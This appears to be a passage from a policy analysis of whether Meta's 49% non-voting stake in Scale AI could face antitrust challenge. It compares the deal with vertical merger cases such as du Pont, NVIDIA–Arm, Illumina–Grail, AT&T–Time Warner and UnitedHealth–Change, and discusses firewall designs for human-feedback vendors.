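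The court ruled that section 7 covers a supplier's stake in its customer, and that the government can sue whenever the stake threatens competition, even long after the purchase. The court rejected du Pont's defense that it had bought the shares only as an investment. A du Pont executive had written during the purchases that the stake would secure General Motors' business in several products. The court found a violation even though it accepted that senior people at both companies had acted honorably.

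A second ruling, in 1961, bears more directly on non-voting stakes. A lower court had let du Pont keep its shares but passed the votes to du Pont's own shareholders. The Supreme Court instead ordered du Pont to sell, because keeping the shares would still have given the two companies a common financial interest. If Newcomer's report about Scale is right, the votes attached to Meta's stake went to a Meta executive, who also has reason to want Meta to succeed.

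The comparison has limits. Du Pont was a supplier that owned part of its customer, and the injured companies were other paint and fabric makers, which lost the chance to sell to General Motors. Meta is a customer that owns part of its supplier, so any injured companies would be Scale's other customers. Du Pont's shares also carried votes when it bought them, unlike Meta's. Courts in later vertical cases have asked for more evidence about how a particular market works than the 1957 majority did.

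Still, the precedent means Meta's stake remains open to challenge. If Scale became much more important to other labs in 2030, the government could sue then over the 2025 purchase.

### What authorities have reviewed

There is no public record of the FTC, the Justice Department, the European Commission or the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewing Meta's deal. An FTC spokesperson declined to comment in June 2025, according to a Reuters story carried by InnovationAus, *Meta’s US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships*. In the same story, Senator Elizabeth Warren said antitrust enforcers should investigate the deal and block it if it broke the law. The Star wrote in January 2026 that regulators had scrutinized "the deals" on its list, but did not say which regulators, if any, had looked at Meta's. US agencies often investigate without announcing it, so a confidential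 inquiry is possible.

Authorities did look at several similar deals.

| Deal | What the buyer got | Authority | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | Most of the staff and use of the AI models | FTC | Inquiry opened; no enforcement by June 2025 |
| Microsoft–Inflection | The same | CMA | Treated as a merger and cleared, September 2024 |
| Amazon–Adept | Founders and other staff | FTC | Closed without further action, according to a Reuters source |
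| Amazon–Anthropic | A minority stake and a cloud partnership | CMA | Outside its powers, September 2024 |
| Meta–Scale | 49% without votes; the founder | None known | None |

The CMA's Inflection decision shows that an authority can treat hiring a team as a merger. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for review because Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million then required and the two companies did not meet the alternative test, based on market share.

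Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to review deals in which one company has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK sales, provided the other company has a link to the UK. Meta probably qualifies because of its social networks. The CMA would still have had to find that Meta had gained "material influence" over Scale, though a seat on the board can help establish that. The CMA normally has only four months after a deal becomes public to open an in-depth inquiry, so it is probably too late to open one.

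The European Commission can generally review a deal only if the buyer gains control, which a minority stake without votes seldom provides. Torys reports that the Commission is encouraging EU countries to refer acquihires to it. But the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that a country can't refer a deal it has no power to review itself. The countries that had asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection then withdrew their requests.

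The FTC has also studied how AI companies share information with their investors. In January 2025, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that the cloud companies could gain sensitive technical and business information. According to the summary by Public Knowledge and the other groups, this includes development methods and confidential work on chip design. The report did not find that any of the partnerships broke the law.

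Those concerns were about what an investor learns from the company it invests in. Anthropic agreed to Amazon's investment and could negotiate what Amazon would see. Google and OpenAI had no say in Meta's investment in Scale, and could protect themselves only by enforcing their contracts with Scale or leaving.

### Hiring deals in 2026

US officials repeatedly criticized acquihires in 2026. In January, FTC chief Ferguson said the agency was starting to examine whether the deals were attempts to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In February, Warren and two other senators urged the agencies to "block or reverse" any that were illegal, as American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* reports. In March, the FTC's top antitrust official said some of these deals appeared designed solely to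 avoid reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

According to Torys, Commissioner Meador worried that companies might acquire talent to keep it from rivals instead of using it. That concern fits human feedback vendors particularly well, since a lab could buy one to keep its scarce specialists from rivals. Even a lab that used the specialists could deprive rivals of them by keeping them busy.

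The agencies also asked the public whether to change the filing rules, in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). They were considering new requirements for acquihires and wrote that some companies were using convertible shares to complete deals before any review. They asked about "other novel transaction forms" but did not mention ordinary non-voting stakes. The comment period closed on May 26.

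In February a federal court in Texas struck down the longer merger filing form that the FTC had introduced a year earlier, which included a section on supply relationships between the merging companies. The FTC appealed and went back to accepting the old form. The agencies get less information about vertical deals from that form, but the ruling doesn't change which deals companies have to report.

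In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC was learning of acquihires earlier and was still studying whether its powers were sufficient. He added that completed deals can be difficult to unwind. He did not announce a case, and The Star had noted in January that no regulator had yet undone such a deal.

### The best case for a challenge

Public Knowledge and the other groups argued that Meta could cut its rivals off from Scale. They called Scale "a dominant force" and said that rivals depended on it. The argument is weak because Surge was larger, Scale tried to keep its customers, and the labs found other vendors.

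The government would do better to argue that Meta's purchase made Scale unsafe for Meta's rivals to use. Customers reportedly left because they feared leaks, and Wang's two jobs made that fear reasonable. Google, Scale's largest customer, had to place its work elsewhere at short notice. If the remaining vendors then charged more or delivered worse data, the deal raised the costs of Meta's rivals, as Allain and colleagues' theory predicts.

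Only the last step lacks public evidence. The government could demand it, including what Google and OpenAI paid per hour before and after June 2025, how long they waited for raters and how much work they rejected. It could also demand Meta's internal documents. Meta seems to have expected the other labs to leave, but a document showing that it wanted them to leave would help the government far more, as du Pont's plans for General Motors' business did in 1957.

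### The best defense

Meta could answer that its rivals' exits prove they could easily do without Scale. Google already had other vendors, and Mercor grew quickly enough to take on more work. The rivals also kept producing strong models, and Google and OpenAI were still ahead of Meta in Artificial Analysis' April 2026 ranking. The government could reply that the rivals would have done even better with Scale's help, but it would need evidence for that.

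Meta could also argue that, without a vote, it can't make Scale refuse to serve anyone. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, told Reuters that the non-voting stake gave Meta "a lot of protection". This is a good answer to a claim that Scale would foreclose rivals, but a weaker one to a claim about information, because Wang can remember what Google was working on whether or not Meta has a vote.

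Finally, the deal may have increased competition among frontier labs. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) noted that nobody considered Meta close to leading the AI market. If Wang and Scale helped Meta catch up, users gained a stronger competitor. Ferguson, whose agency might have to bring the case, told MLex a year later that "the LLM [large language model] market is so competitive right now".

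Meta has the stronger case on the public evidence. The government would have to prove that losing one of several vendors weakened some of the richest companies in the world, and so far those companies show little sign of it. Meta's defense would be weaker if the case concerned a small group of specialists whom rivals could not replace. The same defense would also be much less useful to a lab that bought a stake in Mercor, because Mercor now does so much of the other labs' work that they could not leave quickly.

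Even a government victory might not achieve much. The FTC now brings merger challenges only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, and the du Pont case took 12 years to go from the government's complaint to the order to sell. Selling a minority stake is at least simpler than separating two merged companies. A sale would end Meta's financial interest in Scale, and a court could also order Wang off the board, but he would still know what he has already learned about Google's and OpenAI's past work.

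## Merger cases about rivals' access to a needed input

No court has ruled on a lab's purchase of a human feedback vendor. The closest guides are cases in other industries where a company tried to combine with a supplier its competitors needed. The chip maker NVIDIA tried to buy Arm, whose processor designs NVIDIA's competitors used. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, bought Grail, a cancer test developer that competed with some of Illumina's customers. AT&T, which sold pay television, bought Time Warner, whose channels other pay-television companies carried.

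All three buyers promised to keep supplying their rivals. British regulators thought NVIDIA's promise was unworkable. American judges gave weight to AT&T's promise and told the FTC to reconsider Illumina's. A lab that bought a large vendor would probably make a similar promise.

### NVIDIA and Arm

Arm, a British company, designs processors but sells no chips. It had more than a thousand licensees, according to Constantine Cannon's *FTC Seeks to Maintain the Neutrality of the Switzerland*. Some use a finished Arm design, while others license only the instruction set, the basic commands a processor understands, and design their own processors around it. People in the industry called Arm the "Switzerland" of semiconductors because it supplied all of these companies without competing with them.

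NVIDIA, which licensed Arm's technology, agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm for $40 billion. On December 2, 2021, the FTC sued to stop the deal. It named three products for which both NVIDIA and its competitors relied on Arm: driver-assistance computers for cars, advanced networking chips for data centers, and Arm-based processors for cloud companies. The commissioners voted 4–0. In *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021), Skadden took the vote as a sign that the case did not depend on the commissioners' recent disagreements about vertical mergers.

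The two sides disagreed about whether chip makers could do without Arm. The *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), filed by NVIDIA, Arm and Arm's owner, SoftBank, pointed to x86, the Intel and AMD instruction set that dominates PCs and servers, and to RISC-V, which anyone can use for free. NVIDIA already used RISC-V for one of the processors in its networking chip. But Intel began offering x86 to outside chip designers only in March 2021, and only to customers of its factories.

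British regulators had found the alternatives to Arm weak. According to the CMA's summary of its first review, *NVIDIA* (2021), Arm supplied nearly all the processor designs that networking-chip makers licensed. Two rivals, RISC-V and MIPS, put little pressure on it, and MIPS's owner had announced that it would develop no new versions. Switching was also slow because programmers have to adapt software written for one instruction set before it will run on another.

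NVIDIA said that it had no reason to deny anyone access to Arm's designs. It mainly sold graphics processors, which work alongside the general-purpose processors that Arm designs, so it expected to sell more of its own chips if more companies built Arm-based servers. This argument is reasonable for server processors, although NVIDIA was developing one of its own, but poor for networking chips, where NVIDIA competed directly with other Arm licensees.

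NVIDIA also pointed out that Arm got most of its revenue from makers of mobile phones, a business NVIDIA was not in. That fact helps the FTC's case too, because NVIDIA could have refused a few competitors in data centers and kept the phone makers' royalties. Arm's revenue was $1.98 billion in the year to March 2021, so even losing everything outside phones would have cost less than $1 billion, or under 6% of NVIDIA's revenue. The CMA concluded that the gains from such a strategy would probably exceed the costs, partly because these markets were new and growing fast.

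The FTC also raised objections that apply closely to feedback vendors. Licensees routinely gave Arm sensitive information so that it could help them design and test their products, because Arm did not compete with them. The FTC expected hundreds of chip companies to hesitate to work closely with Arm if NVIDIA could see their plans, according to the Reuters story *U.S. says Nvidia-Arm deal harms market for networking, self-driving car chips*. It also expected Arm to stop developing features that might hurt NVIDIA.

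NVIDIA had offered regulators eight commitments. A separate company would hold the sole right to license Arm's processor designs outside China and would license them to everyone on non-discriminatory terms. Competitors would get the same technical support as before and receive new designs at substantially the same time as NVIDIA's engineers. A firewall would keep licensees' secrets from NVIDIA.

The CMA rejected a similar offer because it did not think anyone could specify the required conduct clearly enough to monitor or enforce it. The contracts were complicated, the technology kept changing, and NVIDIA might find ways around the rules. In their answer to the FTC, the companies denied that Arm gave all licensees the same designs at the same time or on the same terms. If a supplier already treats customers differently, an inspector will find it hard to tell an ordinary commercial decision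 from an attempt to hurt a rival. Feedback vendors also favor some customers over others, so they would pose the same problem.

NVIDIA and SoftBank called off the deal on February 8, 2022, citing "significant regulatory challenges" (NVIDIA and SoftBank, 2022). NVIDIA had paid a $1.25 billion deposit that it could not recover if regulators withheld approval. The FTC said it was the first time in many years that companies had abandoned a vertical merger the agency was fighting in litigation. No judge ruled on the FTC's claims. The CMA's findings were also provisional, because at that stage it needed to find only a realistic prospect of harm. It canceled its in-depth inquiry the day the deal ended (CMA, *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*).

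Arm and Scale were both neutral suppliers to competitors who trusted them with their plans, and in each case one of those competitors wanted to buy all or part of the supplier. Google could start moving its work from Scale to other vendors within a week of that deal's announcement, but most Arm licensees would have had to stay. They could have protected themselves only by telling Arm less, and would have received worse technical help as a result.

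A lab could be in that position with a vendor whose specialists or RL environments it couldn't replace. It might keep the contract but send vaguer guidelines and older versions of its model, which would make the data less useful. An authority that looked only for customers the vendor had refused or lost would miss this harm.

### Illumina and Grail

Grail developed a blood test that looks for signs of many kinds of cancer at once. Grail and its competitors needed machines that could read enormous numbers of DNA fragments accurately, and the FTC found that only Illumina's were good enough. Illumina had founded Grail and later reduced its stake. In September 2020 it announced it would buy the whole company, and it completed the purchase in August 2021 without waiting for American and European authorities to finish their reviews.

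The FTC argued that after the merger, Illumina would earn a profit on each Grail test as well as on the supplies it sold to Grail's competitors. In an invented example, Illumina earns $100 on the supplies for each competitor's test and $400 on each Grail test. Cutting off a competitor then increases Illumina's profit if more than one in four of the competitor's lost customers buy from Grail instead.

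A feedback vendor's trade-off is different because labs pay for each batch of data only once, so the vendor's loss from refusing a customer doesn't grow with the customer's sales. If the customer sells billions of dollars of AI services, that loss may be small compared with what the vendor's owner could gain. Labs' main protection is that they can buy the data elsewhere, while Grail's competitors had no other source of sequencing machines.

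To answer the FTC's concern, Illumina wrote a standard supply contract, the Open Offer, that any American developer of cancer tests could sign. For 12 years, Illumina would have to sell that developer the same products and services as it sold Grail, at the same prices. Outside auditors would check that Illumina complied, and an arbitrator would settle disputes.

The FTC's commissioners still ordered Illumina to sell Grail in 2023. They treated the Open Offer as a proposed remedy, which would have to "foresee and foreclose all possible ways" that Illumina could hurt Grail's competitors, according to Paul, Weiss' *Fifth Circuit Accepts Vertical Harm Theory*. Illumina could, for example, deliver a new machine late or give slow technical help, and a contract can't list every tactic.

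Illumina appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which upheld most of the FTC's reasoning in *Illumina v. FTC* (2023). The court rejected Illumina's constitutional objections and found enough evidence that Illumina could harm Grail's competitors and had reason to. But it ruled that the FTC had judged the Open Offer by the wrong standard, and sent the case back to the agency.

The FTC and the Fifth Circuit disagreed about when to consider the Open Offer and how much of the harm it had to remove. A merger case in an American court usually has three steps. The government shows that the merger is likely to reduce competition, the companies try to rebut this, and the government then has to prove its case overall. The FTC wanted to consider the offer only after it had found the merger illegal, when deciding on a remedy. The Fifth Circuit held that the offer belonged in the second step, because it was part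 of the market in which the merged company would operate. Illumina had to show only that, with the offer in place, the merger was no longer likely to lessen competition substantially, even if some harm remained.

The difference could decide a case. A supply contract that blocked the nine most damaging ways of hurting a rival, but not a minor tenth, would fail the FTC's test but might well pass the court's.

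Two days after the ruling, Illumina said it would give up Grail, so nobody found out whether the Open Offer was good enough. In June 2024, Illumina made Grail an independent public company, keeping a 14.5% stake (Illumina, 2024). Truth on the Market's *FTC v. Illumina/Grail* (2024) argues that the divestiture was a loss for consumers and that the FTC had failed to explain how far the ruling supported Illumina's main argument. The criticism is fair on the law, but the court had also accepted that Grail's competitors were in danger without the offer.

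The European case collapsed for a different reason. Grail had no sales anywhere when Illumina announced the deal, so the purchase was too small for the usual European or national reviews. The European Commission invited EU countries to refer it anyway, and France did so, joined by five other countries. The Commission then prohibited the purchase, ordered Illumina to undo it and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it too early.

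In the Illumina-Grail case, the EU's highest court ruled on September 3, 2024, that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review. Companies must be able to tell easily whether a deal needs review and by whom, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). Mondaq reports that the Commission withdrew the prohibition, the order and the fine three days later. By then Illumina had already divested Grail.

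The court did not find the deal harmless. Its ruling matters most for purchases of small, young suppliers. If a lab bought a startup that built valuable RL environments but had few European sales, the Commission might be unable to review the deal, however much the lab's rivals depended on the startup.

### AT&T and Time Warner

Time Warner's Turner division licensed channels such as CNN and TNT to cable and satellite companies. AT&T owned the satellite company DirecTV and a smaller cable service. When AT&T bought Time Warner, the government claimed that Turner would be able to charge AT&T's competitors more. It did not claim that Turner would refuse to supply them, and the Justice Department's expert, the economist Carl Shapiro, thought that supplying them would remain profitable.

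Shapiro used John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which a party gets a better price if it would lose less from not reaching a deal. When a television company and Turner can't agree, the company loses Turner's channels, which the industry calls a blackout. If AT&T owns Turner, some of the viewers who leave the company because of the blackout will subscribe to AT&T's DirecTV instead. A blackout therefore costs the merged company less than it would have cost Turner alone, so Turner can bargain harder.

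In the simplest version, the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, and the yearly fee is

F = (D − A + B) / 2

D is what the television company would lose in a blackout, A is the advertising revenue Turner would lose, and B is what Turner's owner would gain from viewers who switched to it. B is zero before the merger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a blackout the television company would lose 200,000 subscribers, each worth $500 a year in profit before it pays the fee, and Turner would lose $20 million in advertising. D is then $100 million and the fee is $40 million. After the merger, if a fifth of the departing subscribers would go to AT&T and earn it $500 each, B is $20 million and the fee rises to $50 million. The threat of a blackout is enough to raise the fee, even though the channels never go dark.

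Shapiro predicted that AT&T's competitors would pay Turner $587 million more a year. He also predicted that AT&T would save $352 million, because Turner would no longer add a markup on the channels it sold to AT&T. He then estimated how much of each change would reach viewers, and concluded that viewers would pay $286 million more in 2016, with larger increases later.

The trial judge did not believe that prices would rise at all, and the D.C. Circuit upheld this in *United States of America v. AT&T, Inc., et al* (2019). The judge accepted Nash's theory in general but found that a long blackout would still be so costly for Turner after the merger that competitors would have little more reason to fear one than before. Time Warner's chief executive compared the change to being hit by a 950-pound weight instead of a 1,000-pound one.

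The judge also doubted Shapiro's numbers. The predicted fee increase depends on how many subscribers would leave in a blackout, and Shapiro had taken that figure from a consultant's report for another cable company without knowing that someone had later changed it. In the example above, if half as many subscribers would leave, the predicted increase falls from $10 million to $5 million. Shapiro's model also ignored Turner's existing contracts, which would hold down its fees until about 2021.

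AT&T's expert, the economist Dennis Carlton, instead examined how prices changed when other television distributors and channel owners merged or separated, and found no statistically significant effect. This was probably the most damaging evidence against the government, which had no comparable study. But one of those deals, Comcast's purchase of NBC Universal, had gone ahead only on condition that NBC accept arbitration with distributors, and that condition may have kept prices from rising.

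AT&T had copied that condition. A week after the government sued, Turner sent about 1,000 distributors an irrevocable offer of arbitration, open for seven years. If a distributor and Turner could not agree on a new contract, the distributor could demand arbitration and keep carrying the channels on the old terms until the arbitration ended. Each side would propose a price and the arbitrator would have to choose one of them, as in baseball salary disputes. This discourages extreme demands. If the channels are worth $45 million and the distributor offers $40 million, Turner will probably lose if it demands $70 million.

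The offer weakened the threat that Shapiro's theory depended on, and Shapiro admitted that including the offer would require "a completely different model". The D.C. Circuit thought the offer made the government's economic arguments largely irrelevant for seven years. Hogan Lovells (2019) concluded that courts can't ignore such promises in vertical cases, even when companies make them voluntarily. The Justice Department did not appeal further.

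The government lost because its evidence was weak, and the appeals court did not reject its theory. The judges called some of the trial judge's statements problematic, but they could overturn only factual findings that were clearly wrong. They also noted that a vertical merger can be illegal because it reduces quality or innovation, even without proof of higher prices. The government had not made that argument about Time Warner, but it would be the natural one to make about a feedback vendor, whose customers have more to fear from weaker raters than from higher prices.

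In Shapiro's theory, any benefit the owner would get if bargaining broke down can raise the price, even if the benefit is too small to make refusing the rival worthwhile, as the refusal test described earlier requires. The price rises more if the owner has full control but only a partial stake. If the owner received 49% of the profits, the fee in the example would rise by about $20 million instead of $10 million, because the owner would keep everything it gained from customers who switched but bear only 49% of the lost fees and advertising.

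For ordinary rating work, the increase would still be close to zero, because labs can switch vendors easily. The threat would be more serious for specialists whom no other vendor could supply.

### Promises that a feedback vendor could make

There is no public sign that Scale offered other labs a long-term supply contract or an arbitrator when it made its promises to customers in June 2025. Unlike the other three buyers, Meta had no pending review or lawsuit to give it a reason to make such an offer.

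Such an offer probably wouldn't have kept Google as a customer. A guaranteed supply at a fair price protects a customer against refusal or overcharging, but Google reportedly feared leaks. Arbitration can add to that fear, since the customer may have to describe its project to win the dispute.

A promise of supply would be more useful to labs that depended on one vendor, as they might if a lab bought Mercor. But its terms would have to differ from those in Illumina's and Turner's promises. An arbitrator can compare what distributors pay for CNN because they all get the same channel. Comparing rates would be less informative for human feedback, because two labs that pay the same rate for doctors may get doctors of very different ability.

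Equal terms also wouldn't determine which lab gets experts first when they are scarce. Illumina could build more machines as demand grew, but a vendor can't quickly find more specialists in a rare disease. Its contract would need to reserve hours for each lab or limit the share its owner could use. If the owner had been using 30 of a vendor's 100 specialists before the purchase, the vendor could promise to keep the other 70 available to everyone else.

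Checking whether a vendor assigns better raters to the lab that owns it would require the vendor's records of who worked for whom. An auditor could use them to compare the experience and test scores of the owner's raters with those of raters assigned to other labs. This would be stronger evidence than a rival could get by testing its own batches, where a small drop in accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance.

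Arbitration would often be too slow, since a small rating job could be over before the arbitrator decided. Turner's rule that the old terms continue during a dispute works well for a channel that changes little from year to year. It would also help with repeat orders of ratings, but a lab that wants a new kind of task would have no old terms to continue.

The table compares the three inputs with feedback labor. Feedback labor appears twice because general raters are much easier to replace than rare specialists. The switching times are rough inferences from how each product works.

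| Input | Suppliers | Time to switch | Cost of refusing a rival | Could anyone check a supply promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's processor designs | One main licensor, with weak alternatives | Probably years | Low if NVIDIA refused only a few competitors | Poorly, according to the CMA |
| Illumina's sequencing machines | One good enough, according to the FTC | Probably years | The profit on that rival's supplies | Largely for price, less well for support and new products |
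| Turner's channels | Many channel owners, but only one source of CNN | No exact substitute | Very high, in fees and advertising | Yes, because a missing channel is obvious and an arbitrator can set the fee |
| General raters | Many vendors | Weeks | The vendor's profit on work it can't replace | Partly, with questions whose answers the lab knows |
| Rare specialists | Few in some fields | Perhaps months | Low if other labs want their time | Only with access to the vendor's staffing records |

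## Merger cases about rivals' confidential data

In two American merger cases, the government worried that the buyer would learn its competitors' confidential information. Broadcom, which designed chips for the network-equipment maker Cisco, bought Cisco's only competitor in one product. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, bought a company that handled other insurers' claims. Both deals went ahead with firewalls. The government imposed Broadcom's, while UnitedHealth wrote its own and persuaded a judge that it would comply.

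### Broadcom and Brocade

In November 2016, Broadcom agreed to buy Brocade for $5.9 billion. Only Brocade and Cisco made fibre channel switches, which connect servers to data storage. Broadcom supplied both companies with the custom chip that is the most expensive and complicated part of a switch. A switch maker and its supplier design this chip together, so Broadcom knew a good deal about Cisco's plans.

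The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* describes two dangers. Broadcom could use Cisco's information to make Cisco a weaker competitor, for instance by copying a feature before Cisco released it. The information could also help the only two sellers avoid competing hard, which would keep prices high. New competitors were unlikely to enter the market because it was slowly shrinking.

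Broadcom offered to separate the unit that worked with Cisco from Brocade, according to Business Insider's *Cisco is relieved the FTC stepped in to protect it*. The FTC made this a binding order in 2017 by a 2–0 vote. Under the order:

- Only authorized people in the group that makes and sells Cisco's chips may see Cisco's confidential information. They work in separate premises, use a separate computer system and sign non-disclosure agreements.
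- They may use the information only to design, make and sell chips for Cisco.
- Anyone who leaves the group must wait 12 months before working on fibre channel switches or on the chips for Brocade's.
- A monitor appointed by the FTC checks compliance for five years, which the agency can extend to ten.

The order also incorporated the confidentiality terms of four earlier contracts between the companies, so Cisco no longer had to rely on suing Broadcom to enforce them.

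### What UnitedHealth could learn from Change

Change Healthcare ran the largest US clearinghouse, a network that carries claims from doctors and hospitals to insurers and returns the insurers' decisions. UnitedHealth agreed to buy Change in January 2021 for about $13 billion. The Justice Department and two states sued to stop the deal in February 2022.

Claims show which employers use which insurer and how healthy their workers are. A processed claim can also show the insurer's discounts and its rules for deciding what to pay. In *United States of America et al v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2022), Judge Carl Nichols found that just over half of commercial medical claims touched Change's network. Change had the right to reuse the data from about half of those, or a quarter of all commercial medical claims. For many of UnitedHealth's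 main rivals, the reusable share was between 12% and 21%.

The government argued that UnitedHealth's insurer would use this data to copy its rivals, and that the rivals would foresee this and innovate less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival insurer can spend $20 million on a better way to spot unjustified bills, which will earn $15 million a year until competitors copy it. If copying takes three years, the insurer earns $45 million and the project is worthwhile. If UnitedHealth can work out the method from claims data within a year, the insurer earns at most $15 million and won't start. Allain and colleagues' theory predicts the same effect, and in both cases the fear of being copied is enough to reduce innovation, even if no copying happens.

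### Why the judge rejected the claim

Nichols assumed for the sake of argument that UnitedHealth would gain some new data, but noted that it already held a lot. About 220 of the country's 230 insurers were customers of Optum, UnitedHealth's services business. The government's data expert had not measured how much of Change's data would be new to Optum. The trial also produced no evidence that Optum had ever passed a rival's data to UnitedHealth's insurer.

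Judge Nichols then compared what UnitedHealth could gain from misusing data with what it could lose. Customers outside the group had brought Optum about $63 billion in revenue the year before. They regarded Optum as a single business, so if one part misused their data, all the others could have lost customers too. The government's economist replied that the loss would be negligible because most customers would stay and would never find out, but Nichols called this speculation.

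UnitedHealth had banned its businesses from sharing competitors' secrets with each other since 2007. In May 2022, three months after the government sued, it adopted a more specific policy for Change. The policy barred staff from giving customers' secrets to competing UnitedHealth businesses or using them for those businesses' benefit, and it limited access to people who needed the information for their jobs. Customers could typically audit Optum's safeguards under their contracts. UnitedHealth Group (2022) also said in its post-trial brief that the Justice Department had approved similar mergers because of firewalls.

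The government's best evidence of a motive came from UnitedHealth's own files. ProPublica reported that in January 2020 the consulting firm McKinsey told UnitedHealth it could use Change's data to "optimize benefit design" for its insurer. UnitedHealth's deal team repeated this to the chief executive that April, and an internal document warned of "antitrust concerns". Nichols gave more weight to executives who testified that they had never planned to use rivals' data this way. The documents show that people at UnitedHealth recognized the data's value, but not that the company had decided to use it despite the risk.

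The government's case on innovation was even weaker. No rival insurer testified for the government that it would innovate less, and employees of Cigna, Aetna and Anthem said they would compete as hard as ever. Their testimony is weak evidence, because few employees would say anything else in public. But the government had the burden of proof, and its only evidence was its economist's prediction.

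A former Cigna employee gave a more revealing answer, saying that Cigna would still innovate but would be "more careful" about where it put its payment rules. The concern was ClaimsXten, Change's software for checking claims, which holds insurers' own rules. UnitedHealth had already agreed to sell ClaimsXten to the investment firm TPG for $2.2 billion. Nichols ordered the sale, so UnitedHealth never owned the product that this witness would have avoided.

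### What has happened since

UnitedHealth completed the purchase two weeks after the ruling. The government filed a notice of appeal in November 2022 (Applied Antitrust, 2024), but the deal stood. There is no public finding that UnitedHealth has given Change's data to its insurer, and no clear public evidence that rival insurers have innovated less.

The question is still open. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department had opened another antitrust investigation of UnitedHealth, this time into how its businesses deal with each other (Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse). That July a shareholder sued, alleging that UnitedHealth had never set up proper firewalls between Optum and its insurance business (Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth Group, officials sued over Justice Department probe*).

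Accounts conflict on what an amended shareholder complaint from August 2026 alleges. Potter (2026), in *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*, writes that the complaint no longer relies on the claim that the firewalls never existed. According to a summary on Webull, it still accuses UnitedHealth of misleading the court about them.

In a separate suit, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce accuses a different part of UnitedHealth of something similar. The chamber alleges that UnitedHealth's insurer, which ran the chamber's health benefits program, used confidential information from that work to win over the chamber's members (Emerson, 2026, *Ohio Chamber sues UnitedHealthcare over alleged effort to poach members*). The suit doesn't concern Change. A firewall between Optum and the insurer wouldn't have prevented the alleged misuse, because the insurer held the information itself.

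Many customers left Change in 2024 because a cyberattack that February forced it to take many of its systems offline. The breach exposed information about 192.7 million people, according to Nixon Peabody (2025). Hospitals and medical practices needed another way to get paid, and some that had switched temporarily later signed longer contracts with Change's competitors (Reuters' *UnitedHealth tech unit's rivals say new, post-hack customers are staying* (2024)). These departures show that an outage can drive customers away from a supplier, but they aren't evidence of whether customers trusted the firewall.

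The attack showed how hard it was to switch clearinghouses. In an American Medical Association survey, 25% of respondents said that switching was too expensive, and 36% cited incompatible systems or exclusive contracts.

### Why labs left Scale when the court trusted UnitedHealth

Nichols trusted UnitedHealth with rivals' data largely because it had an incentive to keep its customers. Scale had the same incentive, but Google reportedly began leaving within a week, before anyone had shown that Scale had misused any data.

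Both can make sense, because the judge had to decide whether misuse was likely, while a customer has to decide whether a small risk is worth taking. A judge would rightly call a leak unlikely if its chance was 3%, but in the exit model described earlier, that risk was enough to make a lab leave if switching suppliers was cheap.

Insurers had much less choice than labs, because doctors and hospitals usually decide which clearinghouse carries a claim. In its closing slides, the Justice Department (2022) argued that insurers could not cut Change out. If so, UnitedHealth Group had less to fear from misusing their data. UnitedHealth argued that customers would go elsewhere if it misused their data. That would give it good reason not to, but customers who could leave would also have no need to wait and see whether it did. Labs that used Scale were in the position UnitedHealth described.

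Meta also had less to lose than UnitedHealth if customers discovered misuse. Suppose the chance of discovery is 10%, and the supplier would then lose a year's profit from those customers. With an illustrative margin of 5% on $63 billion, UnitedHealth's expected loss is $315 million. If Scale kept 30% of its 2024 revenue of $870 million as profit, Meta's 49% share would be about $128 million and its expected loss about $13 million. Lawsuits and damage to Meta's reputation would add to this, but the risk of losing Scale's revenue would do little by itself to deter Meta from misusing rivals' secrets.

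The incentive to protect customers' data also shrinks as customers leave. Once Google has left, Scale can't lose Google's business by misusing the Google files it still holds, though it would still risk lawsuits and the loss of its remaining customers' trust.

UnitedHealth could also point to years in which Optum had held rivals' data without a known breach. Scale had no such record as a company half-owned by a lab. Within days of its promises, reporters found that anyone with a link could open its customers' documents.

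If the government challenged Meta's stake, it could point to customers who acted on their fear, which it could not do against UnitedHealth. It would still have to prove that competition suffered.

### What a believable firewall would need

The table compares the Broadcom order, the UnitedHealth policy and the promises Scale made in June 2025.

| | Broadcom | UnitedHealth | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
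| Form | Government order | Company policy and customer contracts | Public promises, besides any contracts |
| Who may see rivals' secrets | An identified group with its own premises and computer system | Staff who need them for their jobs | No one at Meta, except what Alexandr Wang may see as a director |
| Staff who change jobs | 12-month wait | No waiting period in the terms the judge quoted | No waiting period announced |
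| Outside check | Monitor for 5 to 10 years | Audits by customers | None announced |
| Who can weaken it | The FTC | UnitedHealth, though contracts limit it | Scale, though contracts may limit it |

Broadcom's order is the best model, but a feedback vendor would have to adapt it because many more people may see the confidential data. Only a limited group needed Cisco's data, while a vendor may show a lab's instructions to thousands of freelancers working from home.

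The strictest rules should cover project managers and quality reviewers, because they see a whole project. They should have to wait before working for the owner, as Broadcom's staff must. After twelve months, most of what they know about a particular model's weaknesses would be out of date, though their knowledge of a guideline or a private test set might not be. A rater who has seen a few dozen tasks knows much less, and a year's wait would be impractical for people who take one short job after another. Barring raters from similar work for the owner for, say, three months might be enough. This would also protect rivals' access to labor, because it would stop the owner from pulling scarce specialists off a rival's project.

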